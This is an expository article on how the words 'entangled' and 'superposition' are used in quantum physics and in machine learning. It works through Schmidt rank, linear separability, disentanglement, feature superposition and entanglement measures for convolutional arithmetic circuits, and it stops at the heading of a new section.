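# Quantum entanglement, linear separability, disentanglement and feature superposition: four properties that machine-learning writing confuses

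## What the four terms describe

A researcher who writes of a neural network that "these features are entangled" can mean any of four things. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers. A feature is a property of the input, such as the language of a text, whose value the network is thought to represent. Physicists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers each have their own test for whether things are "entangled", and these tests can give different results for the same network.

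The sentence may be a claim about a whole and its parts: the description of two parts together does not break up into one description for each. When the whole is a joint quantum state, this is quantum entanglement, and the check is to name the parts and try to write the whole as a product. Or the claim may concern labelled examples, say French texts and English ones, that lie so mixed up that no flat boundary has all the French on one side. Linear separability then fails, and one finds out by searching for the boundary. (A looser relative, class tangling, compares distances between examples of different classes with distances inside a class.)

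Researchers who build image models usually mean that changing one property of an object, for example its colour, also changes the part of the network's code that should hold only another, such as its position. Such a code lacks disentanglement, which researchers measure by varying one cause at a time and recording which numbers in the code change. People who study the insides of language models often mean that the network stores features along overlapping directions, so that a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. This is feature superposition if some decoder can still recover the values, so researchers have to measure both the overlap and the recovery.

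The four properties differ in how they can be changed as well as in how they are measured. If classes are not linearly separable, a curved boundary may still separate them. If a representation is not disentangled, so that one cause changes several coordinates, rotating the coordinates is sometimes enough to fix it. Rotation does not help with feature superposition, where directions overlap, which requires a better decoder or a wider layer. An entangled quantum state remains entangled under any change of coordinates within its parts.

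### Activation vectors and how researchers read them

Suppose a layer has two neurons that output 2 and 1 for some input. The list (2, 1) is the layer's activation vector for that input. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

A basis is a set of reference directions used to give a vector's coordinates. In the basis of the two neurons, (2, 1) means two steps along the first axis and one along the second. Rotating the reference directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), changes the coordinates to (2.12, −0.71) but leaves the vector itself unchanged.

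The neuron basis deserves special attention only in some cases. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged when the architecture sets its axes apart, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, have no such step, so one can apply any reversible linear map to them and undo it in the weights that follow. The coordinates are then completely different, but the model's outputs are the same.

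A direction is a vector with its length disregarded. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) point the same way, and the second has length 1. The inner product compares a vector with a direction by multiplying their entries pairwise and adding the products. For (2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which is how far the vector extends along that direction. An inner product of zero means a right angle. The inner product of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, so these two directions overlap.

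A neural network represents features as directions in its activations. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of features. Suppose the direction for French is (1, 0), the direction for dogs is (0.6, 0.8), and the network adds a feature's direction to the activations whenever the feature is present. A French text that doesn't mention a dog then produces (1, 0), an English text that mentions one produces (0.6, 0.8), and a French text that mentions one produces the sum of the two directions, (1.6, 0.8).

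The additive picture is called the linear representation hypothesis, and a network may not fit it. Elhage and colleagues present it as a substantive claim supported by evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a distinction by Sharkey and colleagues (2025) between a weak form, in which some concepts fit this picture, and a strong form, in which all of them do. The strong form has counterexamples in some models.

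Reading "French" from (1.6, 0.8) by taking the inner product with the French direction gives 1.6 instead of 1. The extra 0.6 comes from the dog feature, and researchers call it interference. A linear probe can remove this error. It is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains on activation vectors to read a property named in advance. In this example, it could learn the weights (1, −0.75). French alone then gives 1, the dog alone gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the two together give 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. These readings are exact, but the weights do not point along the French direction, so a perfect probe may not reveal which direction the network uses to represent a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as sentence length or syntactic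 categories from a layer.

A probe requires someone to name the property first, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller model that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. Suppose the learned set contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). The vector equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or 2 times the third, and training favours the version with fewer terms. A researcher then looks at the inputs on which a direction is strongly active and tries to name it. The method descends from decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters.

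The directions a sparse autoencoder finds are estimates, and the usual scores do not always distinguish good estimates from bad ones. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained sparse autoencoders to keep their directions close to random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Direct sum and tensor product

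Two of the four properties depend on which of the two standard ways one uses to join a pair of vector spaces. Take the vector (1, 2) from a space of dimension 2 and the vector (3, 0, 1) from a space of dimension 3.

The direct sum of (1, 2) and (3, 0, 1) places them end to end to give (1, 2, 3, 0, 1), so their dimensions add, 2 + 3 = 5. The tensor product multiplies each entry of the first by each entry of the second. The result is a grid with rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2), so the dimensions multiply, 2 × 3 = 6. With ten parts of dimension 2, the direct sum has 20 dimensions and the tensor product has 1,024.

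A more important difference is whether the original two vectors can be recovered. Any list of five numbers splits into a first pair and a last triple, so every element of a direct sum can be split. Most two-by-three grids of numbers, however, are not products of a pair and a triple. For example, if the grid with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) were the product of (a, b) and (c, d, e), then ac = 1 and bd = 1, so none of a, b, c and d could be zero. But the grid also requires ad = 0, so no such vectors exist. The grid is a sum of two products, and its Schmidt rank, the smallest number of products that add up to it, is two.

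*Schrödinger, Szilard, and the emergence of the EPR argument* (Lehner and Uffink, 2025) reproduces a letter from November 1926 in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger told Niels Bohr that if one merely thinks of two systems as one, their states combine by multiplication, and that a sum of such products is in general not itself a product. The joint system therefore gains an enormous number of states that nobody can describe by giving a state for each half. "That is probably nonsense," Schrödinger wrote, but he was correct, and physicists still use the tensor product to build the space of a joint quantum system.

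Disentanglement is usually defined with the direct sum. For example, the first two numbers of a code might represent colour and the last three position. Every vector can be split this way, so testing for disentanglement means comparing several inputs to see whether the last three numbers stay the same when only the colour changes. The term therefore doesn't apply to a single activation vector, although a single joint quantum state can be entangled.

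The difference is easy to miss in small cases because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. A researcher can read a list of four activations as two blocks of two or as a 2 × 2 grid, and the values don't determine which reading is correct. If she finds that the grid does not factor, her result describes the activations as arranged in the grid she chose.

### What each test needs

| Property | Object it belongs to | What one must fix first | Test | Changes of basis that alter the answer |
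|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entanglement | A joint quantum state | The split into parts | Is the state a product of one state per part, or a probabilistic mixture of such products? If neither, it is entangled | Those that mix the parts; none inside a single part |
| Linear separability | A labelled set of points | The labels | Does some flat boundary leave each label on its own side? | None, if the change is linear and reversible |
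| Disentanglement | A code for data with several independent causes | The causes (factors of variation) and the parts of the code | When one factor changes, does only its own part move? | Those that mix the parts, including most rotations |
| Feature superposition | A set of features with directions in one layer | The features, how often they occur, the decoder and the permitted error | Do the directions overlap, and does a single decoder still recover each value? | Rotations never; uneven stretching can |

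An example from Shi and colleagues illustrates the last column. Two features start on the two neuron axes, and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, so each is polysemantic, and the code is no longer disentangled if its parts are the individual neurons. The feature directions still meet at a right angle, so there is no superposition. Any labels that a flat boundary could separate before the rotation are still separable by a flat boundary. Entanglement can't be tested until someone proposes a tensor product split.

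The entry on stretching leaves out a disagreement over how to define superposition. For Elhage and colleagues, it means more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues follow Prieto and colleagues (2026), who require overlapping directions and successful recovery, but not more features than dimensions. The French and dog features above, two features in two dimensions, are in superposition only by the newer definition. A reversible linear map can remove their overlap by keeping (1, 0) fixed and sending (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). In a layer without a privileged basis, the next weights can compensate for that map, so the network's outputs stay the same. When features are this few, their overlap therefore depends partly on the coordinates used to describe the network. With three features in two dimensions, some pair must overlap in every basis.

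### Where the words came from

"Entanglement" is the oldest of the four terms. Schrödinger (1935) introduced it to physics in *Discussion of Probability Relations Between Separated Systems*, published that October. His German article for general readers, which contains the cat thought experiment, followed in November and December. By 1935 the phenomenon had troubled him for nine years. According to Lehner and Uffink, his notebooks from the 1920s already discuss "irresolvable" joint states, which he encountered while trying to answer Werner Heisenberg about how two coupled oscillators exchange energy. He coined the word to draw attention to what he saw as a fundamental problem in the accepted interpretation of quantum mechanics.

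"Linear separability" was a term in 1960s pattern recognition. Nilsson (1964) used it in the title of a research report, *Linear Separability of Signal Space as a Basis for Adaptive Mechanisms*, and Minsky and Papert (1967) used it in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* to ask what a perceptron could do. A perceptron is an early learning machine that adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers already knew that it would find suitable weights if any existed, so the open question was for which patterns they exist. No weights on the separate inputs work for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The term described what a machine could compute directly from its inputs, and researchers only later applied the same test to the layers inside a network.

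Disentanglement in machine learning has nothing to do with physics. Elhage and colleagues trace the goal to a 2013 position paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who wanted representations that "disentangle the factors of variation" in data. Researchers working on generative models then tried to represent rotation, lighting and other factors with one coordinate each, and from around 2016 they tried to do so without labels. A representation that fails to separate the factors is naturally called "entangled", which is probably one way the adjective came into machine learning without its physical meaning.

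"Superposition" took longer to settle. The earliest use of the term for neural networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is by Arora and colleagues. They proposed that the vector of a word with several senses is roughly a sum of one vector per sense. Separately, researchers who inspected individual neurons kept finding ones that responded to unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis was developed to explain these neurons, as part of the "Circuits" programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. The toy models of 2022 then showed the effect in small trained networks whose features were known in advance.

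Physicists used the word "superposition" long before machine-learning researchers did, for any weighted sum of states. A single particle can be in a superposition without a second system, so even in physics the term does not mean entanglement. Shi and colleagues had to exclude quantum superposition from their survey, along with uses of the word for a theorem by Kolmogorov, a coding scheme in communications and a technique for merging models.

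### Overloaded terms

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argued in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that reusing words does damage in machine learning. Among other things, they objected to new technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, such as "thought vectors", "curiosity" or "reading comprehension", because these bring in connotations that nobody has argued for. Once such a term has a technical sense, every later paper must either use it in that sense or give the concept another name, and either choice confuses readers.

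Their complaint about established terms fits "entangled" more closely. "Deconvolution" meant reversing a convolution, a filtering operation. A paper that did address deconvolution brought the word into deep learning, but later papers used it for any network with a certain kind of upsampling layer, so readers now have to guess which meaning is intended. "Covariate shift" had meant a change in the inputs while the rule linking inputs to labels stays fixed, until an influential paper on network training used it for any change in the inputs. By 2018, a Google Scholar search for the term returned that paper first.

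Lipton and Steinhardt also borrow Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for terms that pack several meanings together. The harm is clearest in their example of "generalization", which can mean doing well on held-out data from the same source or doing well in a new setting. If readers take a result about the first as a claim about the second, the result overstates what the system can do. Similarly, two papers that seem to disagree about "interpretability" may be using the word for different things.

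The essay argues from examples and does not claim to be balanced. Its two authors chose mostly work by established researchers they admired, added lapses of their own, and described their suggestion that the habits were getting worse as speculation. The statistician Andrew Gelman published at least one public response, a blog post in September 2019. According to a reference note in *pAI/MSc* (2026), a paper on machine-learning theory research under human supervision, the post discusses hype, the word "provably" and papers that resemble advertisements, so it seems to add to the essay's complaints more than rebut them. The problem has persisted. In the literature on superposition alone, Shi and colleagues count seven different quantities discussed as "capacity".

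Like "deconvolution", "entangled" had a precise technical meaning before machine learning reused it, and it is now a suitcase word, one that carries several meanings. The original meaning dates from 1935. The newer uses can also be precise if the author names the split, the labels, the factors or the decoder. For example, an author can replace "colour and position are entangled" with "a linear probe for colour fails on this layer once position varies", a longer claim that readers can check.

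## Quantum entanglement: joint states that do not factor

Testing a two-part joint quantum state for entanglement takes a few lines of arithmetic if the state is pure, meaning that one list of numbers describes it completely.

The smallest example is a pair of qubits. A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1. It can also be in a superposition of both, with weights called amplitudes. Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but real ones are enough here. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability of the corresponding measurement result, so the squares add up to one. Two qubits have four joint states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a pure state of the pair gives each one an amplitude.

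### The test for a pure state

The state (00 + 11)/√2 is one of four standard examples known as Bell states. To test whether it factors, we split the system into the first qubit and the second, then arrange the amplitudes in a grid with one row for each state of the first qubit and one column for each state of the second. The rows are (1/√2, 0) and (0, 1/√2).

Rotating the reference directions of the first qubit mixes the grid's rows, and rotating those of the second mixes its columns. For every grid, some pair of rotations (or their complex equivalents) leaves nonzero numbers only on the diagonal, none of them negative. These diagonal numbers are the grid's singular values. In the rotated directions, the state is a sum of products weighted by the singular values, called the Schmidt decomposition. The Bell state's grid is already diagonal, so its singular values are both 1/√2. Both are nonzero,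 so the Schmidt rank is two and the state is entangled.

The rank shows only whether a state is entangled. Physicists measure how entangled it is with the entanglement entropy. The squares of the singular values add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities p, and the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p. For the Bell state, the squares are 1/2 and 1/2, so the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two qubits.

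If each qubit is separately in the equal superposition (0 + 1)/√2, their joint state is the product (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2, whose grid has 1/2 in every place. The two rows are identical, so the rank is one, the singular values are 1 and 0, and the entropy is zero. The pair is in a superposition of all four joint states but is not entangled.

| State | Rows of the grid | Singular values | Schmidt rank | Entropy |
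|---|---|---|---|---|
| (00 + 11)/√2 | (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71) | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 | 1 bit |
| (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (00 + 01 + 10 − 11)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.95 × 00 + 0.32 × 11 | (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.32) | 0.95, 0.32 | 2 | 0.47 bits |

The second and third states differ by one minus sign. Measuring both qubits for 0 or 1 gives all four results with probability 1/4 in each state, yet one state is unentangled and the other is maximally entangled. The test therefore requires the amplitudes with their signs, or measurements in several bases, rather than just the outcome probabilities for one kind of measurement.

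Whether a state is a superposition also depends on the basis. The state (0 + 1)/√2, which physicists write as +, is a superposition of 0 and 1 but a single term in any basis that includes it. Changing the basis of each qubit separately does not change the Schmidt rank.

The entropy also measures how mixed the state of each part is on its own. If a single qubit is in a pure state, some measurement of it has a certain result. For half of a Bell state, every measurement has an even chance of either result. *Entanglement* (Paneru, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) works this out for the closely related state (01 − 10)/√2. The state of one particle alone is the same even mixture whichever basis is used to write the pair, even though the pair as a whole has a definite state.

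### Mixed states

A source of qubits may produce different states at random. The result is a mixed state, and the grid test doesn't apply to it directly. The usual definition, which Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, take from a 1989 paper by Reinhard Werner, covers this case: a state is entangled if it is not a probabilistic mixture of product states. Physicists call a state that is such a mixture separable. (This has nothing to do with linear separability.)

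Suppose a machine flips a fair coin and prepares two qubits in the state 00 for heads and 11 for tails. The qubits are perfectly correlated, but the correlation comes from the coin. Each run produces a product state, so the mixture is separable.

The Bell state (00 + 11)/√2 gives the same results as the coin machine when both qubits are measured for 0 or 1. The results differ when both qubits are measured for + = (0 + 1)/√2 or − = (0 − 1)/√2. The Bell state equals (++ plus −−)/√2, so its qubits still always agree. The coin machine produces either 00 or 11, and each of these gives the four combinations of + and − with equal probability, so its qubits agree only half the time.

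A mixed state is harder to test for entanglement because many recipes produce the same state. Physicists describe a mixed state by a density matrix, which they build by multiplying every pair of amplitudes in each pure state and averaging the resulting tables. Suppose a second machine prepares (00 + 11)/√2 for heads and (00 − 11)/√2 for tails. The products of the amplitude of 00 with that of 11 cancel in the average, which leaves the density matrix of the first machine. The second machine therefore makes a separable state even though it prepares only maximally entangled ones, and no measurement on the qubits can tell the two machines apart. To show that a mixed state is entangled, one has to rule out every recipe that uses only product states.

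For two qubits, or a qubit and a three-state system, a short calculation can determine whether a state is separable or entangled. In general the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast general method. Leonid Gurvits proved this in 2003 by showing that a method for testing separability could also determine whether a list of whole numbers divides into two groups with equal sums. His proof applied to states whose distance from the border between separable and entangled shrinks exponentially as the system grows. Gharibian (2008), in *Strong NP-Hardness of the Quantum Separability Problem*, extended it to distances that shrink only polynomially, so the difficulty isn't confined to states almost exactly on the border. Restricting the problem to real numbers does not make it easy. *Deciding the Attainability of the Multiparameter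 Quantum Fisher Information is NP-Hard* (2026) bases its own hardness proof on a real-number version of Gurvits's result.

This problem never arises for a pure state, because its grid is known and its singular values are routine to compute. A single activation vector would be a pure case in this sense, so computation is not the obstacle to testing one.

### How the split determines the answer

A reversible operation on the first qubit alone rotates the rows of the grid, and one on the second qubit alone rotates the columns. Neither can change the singular values, so neither can change the entanglement. Irreversible local operations can reduce it. For example, measuring one qubit of the Bell state for 0 or 1 leaves the pair in 00 or 11, both of which are products. Paneru and colleagues' statement that local operations can neither increase nor decrease entanglement is therefore too strong.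 Local operations cannot create entanglement between unentangled parts, even if the people holding the parts coordinate by telephone.

An operation on two qubits together can entangle them. The controlled-NOT, for example, flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1. Suppose the first qubit is in the state (0 + 1)/√2 and the second is in the state 0, so their joint state is the product (00 + 10)/√2. The controlled-NOT leaves 00 unchanged and turns 10 into 11, which gives the Bell state (00 + 11)/√2. Applying it again restores the product state.

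Dividing the system into parts differently can produce the same change without any operation on it. Zanardi and colleagues start from a quantum system with four states and ask how to decide whether it supports entanglement. It could be two qubits or one object with four levels, and both have the same four-dimensional space.

Their example uses all four Bell states. Physicists write (00 ± 11)/√2 as Φ+ and Φ−, and (01 ± 10)/√2 as Ψ+ and Ψ−. Each name has a letter and a sign, and the mathematics allows us to treat the letter and the sign as the two parts of the system. Under that split, all four states are products, because each is one letter together with one sign, such as Φ with +.

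Some ordinary products become entangled in exchange. The state (00 + 10)/√2 is a product of two qubit states. Rewritten in Bell states it is (Φ+ plus Φ− plus Ψ+ minus Ψ−)/2. The grid with a row for each letter and a column for each sign has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), the maximally entangled grid from the table above. (The paper also describes 00, 01, 10 and 11 as entangled under the new split, but this is a slip. For example, 00 is the letter Φ with an equal superposition of the two signs, which is a product.)

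Whether an operation can create entanglement also depends on the split. Exchanging two qubits never entangles them, since it turns a product into the same product in the opposite order. But under the letter and sign split, the exchange can create entanglement, because it multiplies the amplitude of Ψ− by −1 and leaves those of the other three Bell states unchanged. For example, it turns (00 + 01)/√2, a product under both splits, into (00 + 10)/√2, which has one bit of entropy under the letter and sign split.

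Zanardi and colleagues define a system's parts by what an experimenter can do. A system has parts if each part has its own set of controllable operations and measurements, if those for one part leave the others undisturbed, and if all of them together generate every possible operation on the system. They prove that any sets meeting these three conditions fix a tensor product split. Calling (00 + 11)/√2 entangled therefore assumes that an experimenter can access each qubit separately. This assumption can fail in some designs for quantum computers that use electron spins, where the interaction between two spins is easier to control than either spin alone. The letter and sign split suits such equipment better. *The entanglement or separability of mixed quantum states* (2012) applies the same requirements of independence and completeness to mixed states.

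A system can also meet the conditions but have little practical use. Zanardi and colleagues give the example of a single highly excited atom, whose energy levels could be labeled as though they belonged to many qubits. Telling the levels apart would require precision that grows exponentially with the size of the computation.

### Physical separation and local measurement

If the two qubits are in different laboratories, the split between them no longer looks like a choice. Each laboratory can rotate and measure its own qubit without disturbing the other. Distance also rules out an ordinary explanation for the correlations, that a signal from one qubit influenced the other. Tests based on Bell's inequality rely on this distance. The inequality limits the correlations that local properties fixed in advance can produce.

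The correlations appear only when the two laboratories compare records. Each laboratory's own results are random, with the same probabilities whatever the other laboratory does, so entanglement can't be detected from one laboratory's results alone or used to send a message.

Separation in space is useful but not necessary for entanglement, according to Korolkova, Sánchez-Soto and Leuchs (2024), in *An operational distinction between quantum entanglement and classical non-separability*. In an example they take from a textbook by Asher Peres, two masses, each vibrating along one line, can be entangled. A single mass vibrating in two directions has exactly the same mathematics, and one can still measure its motion in each direction. In 1996 David Wineland's group entangled a single beryllium ion's position with its internal electronic state, two properties that could not be moved apart because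 they belonged to the same ion.

A single photon can also provide two measurable parts, which are the two paths it can take after meeting a half-silvered mirror. Its state becomes a sum of "photon in the first path, none in the second" and the reverse. The paths are then entangled, although critics objected that there is only one particle to detect. Paneru and colleagues describe transferring the state to two atoms, one in each path, so that whichever atom meets the photon becomes excited. The atoms end up in an entangled state in which one of them is excited, with no fact about which. Each atom interacted only with its own path, and local operations can't create entanglement, so the paths must already have been entangled.

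### The dispute over "classical entanglement"

The grid test works on any vector in a tensor product space, quantum or not. Spreeuw (1998), in *A Classical Analogy of Entanglement*, built such vectors from ordinary light beams. He found that the analogy holds in many respects but fails for entanglement between several particles or between distant ones. He offered it as a guide to intuition, since it cannot replace experiments on separated particles or be used to build a quantum computer.

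Korolkova and Leuchs (2019), in *Quantum correlations in separable multi-mode states and in classically entangled light*, discuss a simple case in which two beams of equal intensity run side by side and are treated as a single object. The first beam is polarised vertically and the second horizontally. A grid with position in the rows and polarisation in the columns has 1/√2 in two opposite corners, just like the Bell state, and its Schmidt rank is two. A polariser that passes only horizontal light lets only the second beam through, so polarisation and position are correlated. If both beams were vertical, the grid would have rank one.

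People in optics disagree about whether to call this entanglement. Joseph Eberly and colleagues argue that it is the same thing as quantum entanglement, because entanglement is a property of vector spaces and belongs to any theory that uses them. In 2015 his group showed that a suitably prepared classical beam can violate Bell's inequality. According to the University of Rochester, where Eberly works, this means that Bell's test distinguishes entangled systems from unentangled ones, not quantum systems from classical ones. Ghose and Mukherjee (2013), in *Entanglement in Classical Optics*, point out that this kind of non-separability is robust in classical light, whereas quantum entanglement is fragile, which makes light beams attractive for imitating quantum information processing.

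Ebrahim Karimi and Robert Boyd rejected the name "classical entanglement" in *Science* in 2015. Korolkova and colleagues report that the two objected because the classical case lacks nonlocality, which they regard as the key feature of entanglement. Paneru and colleagues, including Karimi and Boyd, also call the name a misnomer. They argue that classical electrodynamics already explains everything about such a beam, and that nobody can move a beam's polarisation to one place and its position to another.

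Requiring separation would also exclude Wineland's ion, which is hard to describe as classical. Korolkova and colleagues therefore distinguish the quantum case from the classical one by how measurement works in each. In the quantum case, an experimenter can measure each part, and the two results are random but correlated. With the classical beams, the experimenter makes only one measurement and uses a polariser as a filter, whose setting determines where the light will be found. Filtering is reversible in principle, because recombining the sorted beams restores the original, whereas a measurement produces one result and discards the rest. The classical Bell experiments likewise correlate the way the light was prepared with a single later measurement, while Bell's derivation concerns two independent measurements.

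This criterion classifies the ion and the single photon as quantum and the light beams as classical, a distinction that requiring separation in space does not make. It is also fairly new. Korolkova and Leuchs suggested in their 2019 review that entanglement within a single object does not allow two such measurements, but according to the 2024 paper, it does for the ion. The criterion's drawback is that one can no longer tell from a written state alone whether it is entangled, because that depends on what the symbols stand for.

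Both sides compute the same grid and the same rank, so much of their disagreement is about the word "entanglement". Eberly's definition is consistent, but someone who adopts it can't infer anything quantum from the word "entangled". Other physicists have proposed separate names, and *Novel States of Classical Light and Noncontextuality* (2012) lists "nonseparability", "structural inseparability" and "non-quantum entanglement". *Classical entanglement* (2014) keeps the disputed term but warns against treating it as a substitute for quantum entanglement. The activations of an ordinary neural network are classical numbers, so if their grid does not factor, that could show at most the kind of nonseparability found in light beams.

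### Activation vectors and the missing split

Even this weaker claim requires splitting the vector into two parts, and the resulting "entanglement" can depend on how the neurons are numbered. Suppose a layer of four neurons produces the activation vector (1, 0, 0, 1). Read as a grid, it has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dividing it by its length, so that the squares add up to one, gives the grid of the Bell state, with rank two and one bit of entropy. Swapping the second and fourth neurons, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but turns the vector into (1, 1, 0, 0). Its grid has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which is rank one and therefore not entangled.

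If the basis can be chosen freely, the test can give almost any answer. Liu and Sun, in *On the relative quantum entanglement with respect to tensor product structure*, show that every state in a space whose dimension is not a prime number is a product under some "man-made" split. In finite dimensions, this can be done by choosing a basis whose first vector points along the given vector, then labeling the basis vectors with pairs of numbers. The given vector then has only the label (1, 1), so it is a product. For example, a vector of 4,096 activations is unentangled when such a basis is arranged in a 64 × 64 grid, but another basis gives the same vector six bits of entropy, the maximum for that grid.

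Control over individual neurons supports a direct sum, not the tensor product split that access to individual qubits justifies in physics. A researcher can set any neuron without changing the others, which resembles the independence that Zanardi and colleagues require, but this changes only one entry in the grid. An operation on one part of a quantum system acts on every column in the same way, or on every row in the same way. *Geometric Quantum Computation* (2025) points out that a direct sum does not by itself define a quantum system of two parts. A tensor product structure must also be chosen, based on what one can separately control and measure.

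To apply the test to an activation vector, a researcher would have to say what the rows and columns stand for and why the network treats them as separate parts. Reshaping a list of 4,096 numbers into a 64-by-64 matrix does not establish either. The test is easier to apply to a function of two separate inputs, because the inputs define the split.

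## Entanglement measures applied to the function a network computes

Suppose a network computes a function of x and y, each of which is either 1 or −1. The function's values form a grid with one row for each value of x and one column for each value of y. The entanglement test for pure quantum states applies to this grid once its values are scaled so that their squares add up to one.

The result is the function's entanglement across the split between x and y. The Schmidt rank now counts products of the form g(x)h(y). Machine-learning papers usually call it the separation rank. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) traces this measure to a 2002 paper on numerical analysis.

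### A product and a sum

The grid of the product xy has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is one, the entropy is zero and the function is unentangled. The product is positive when x and y have the same sign and negative when they differ. This is the parity function, a form of "exclusive or", so no straight line separates its positive points from its negative ones.

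The grid of the sum x + y has rows (2, 0) and (0, −2). Both singular values are 2, so the rank is two and the entropy is one bit, the maximum for a 2 × 2 grid. After scaling, the grid is that of the Bell state Φ−. Yet x + y is linear, and the line x + y = 1 separates the point where both inputs are 1 from the other three. Low function entanglement therefore neither implies linear separability nor follows from it.

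Two more functions complete the set of combinations:

| Function | Rows of the grid | Schmidt rank | Entropy | Does a line separate high values from low ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | No |
| (1 − xy)/2 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 2 | 1 bit | No |
| x + y | (2, 0) and (0, −2) | 2 | 1 bit | Yes |
| (1 + x)(1 + y)/4 | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The functions xy and (1 − xy)/2 divide the four points into the same two classes, but the first labels them 1 and −1 and the second labels them 0 and 1. This relabelling makes no difference to a linear classifier, but it raises the entropy from its minimum to its maximum. Function entanglement depends on the numbers a function outputs, so anyone who reports it for a classifier has to state how the classes are coded.

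A function of rank one can take into account whether the two sides of its input are consistent. For example, xy has rank one, and its sign depends only on whether x and y agree in sign. *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021) gives the common reading that a rank-one function cannot do this. That reading is correct for probability distributions, where a single product means that the two sides are independent, but it does not extend to functions such as xy, which can take negative values.

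### Convolutional arithmetic circuits

With more than two inputs, the rank and entropy can depend on which inputs go on the rows. The function (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) has rank one if x₁ and x₂ go on the rows, because it is the product of a function of the row inputs and a function of the column inputs. If x₁ and x₃ go on the rows, each sum contains one row input and one column input. The rank is then four and the entropy is two bits, the maximum for a four-by-four grid.

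*Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, Yakira and colleagues, 2017) applies entanglement measures to convolutional arithmetic circuits, which are image networks that compute by adding and multiplying. The network cuts an image into N patches and applies the same M functions to each patch. Each later layer computes weighted sums of the numbers at each position, one sum per channel, and then multiplies neighbouring positions together within each channel. This repeats until only one position is left. Ordinary convolutional networks take a maximum or an average instead of a product, and also apply a nonlinear function to each number.

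Multiplying everything out gives the score for a class as one long sum:

score = Σ A(d₁, …, d_N) · f_{d₁}(x₁) · … · f_{d_N}(x_N)

Each term in the score picks one of the M functions for every patch, multiplies their values and weights the product by a coefficient A. The coefficients form a tensor, an array with one index per patch and Mᴺ entries, and the network's much smaller set of weights determines all of them. This tensor has the same form as the amplitudes of a quantum state of N particles. An input image corresponds to a product state, and the score is the inner product of that state with the coefficient tensor. To measure entanglement between two groups of patches, one arranges the coefficients in a matrix, with one group's indices on the rows and the other's on the columns, and computes the matrix's rank or entropy.

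The widths of the layers limit the rank. The computation can be drawn as a tree with the patches at its leaves, where each edge carries a fixed number of channels. Levine and colleagues proved that if removing a set of edges leaves no path between two groups of patches, the rank can't exceed the product of the removed edges' channel numbers. The smallest such product gives the tightest limit.

A network with eight patches in a row, four functions per patch, and layers with 4, 4 and 2 channels has a tensor with 65,536 entries. Putting the left four patches on the rows and the right four on the columns turns the tensor into a 256 × 256 matrix. Such a matrix could have rank 256, but this one has rank at most two, because everything from the left half passes through an edge with two channels before it meets the right half. If every other patch goes on the rows instead, the split separates each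 of the four pairs that the network multiplies first. A cut then has to include an edge with four channels in every pair, so the limit is 4⁴ = 256, which is already the largest rank the matrix can have. (The general formula printed in the paper gives 16 for this split, because its exponent for the first layer is half the number of pairs.) When all the channel numbers are powers of one integer, as here, almost every choice of weights reaches the limit.

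The same reasoning shows an advantage of depth. A network with only one hidden layer has a rank across any split of at most the number of channels in that layer. To match the deep network on the alternating split, it would need 256 channels for eight patches and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64.

The design advice follows from where the narrowest cut is. In a picture of a face, the left and right halves are closely related, so a designer should put more channels in the late layers, where the halves meet. If only nearby pixels are related, extra channels are more useful in the early layers. For objects about D patches wide, roughly the first log₂ D layers matter most.

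To test this, Levine and colleagues placed handwritten digits at random positions on black 64 × 64 pixel images. The digits were 8 pixels wide in one task and 32 in the other. The researchers trained two networks with the same number of weights on each task, one with its widest layers at the start and the other at the end. The network with wide early layers did better on the small digits, and the one with wide late layers did better on the large digits. The difference was smaller for larger networks.

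These results agree with the advice, but they come from ordinary convolutional networks with max pooling and ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), which the theorem does not cover. The experiment also compared accuracies without measuring the entanglement of the functions the networks had learned, so wide early layers might help with small digits for some other reason.

### Entanglement in a dataset

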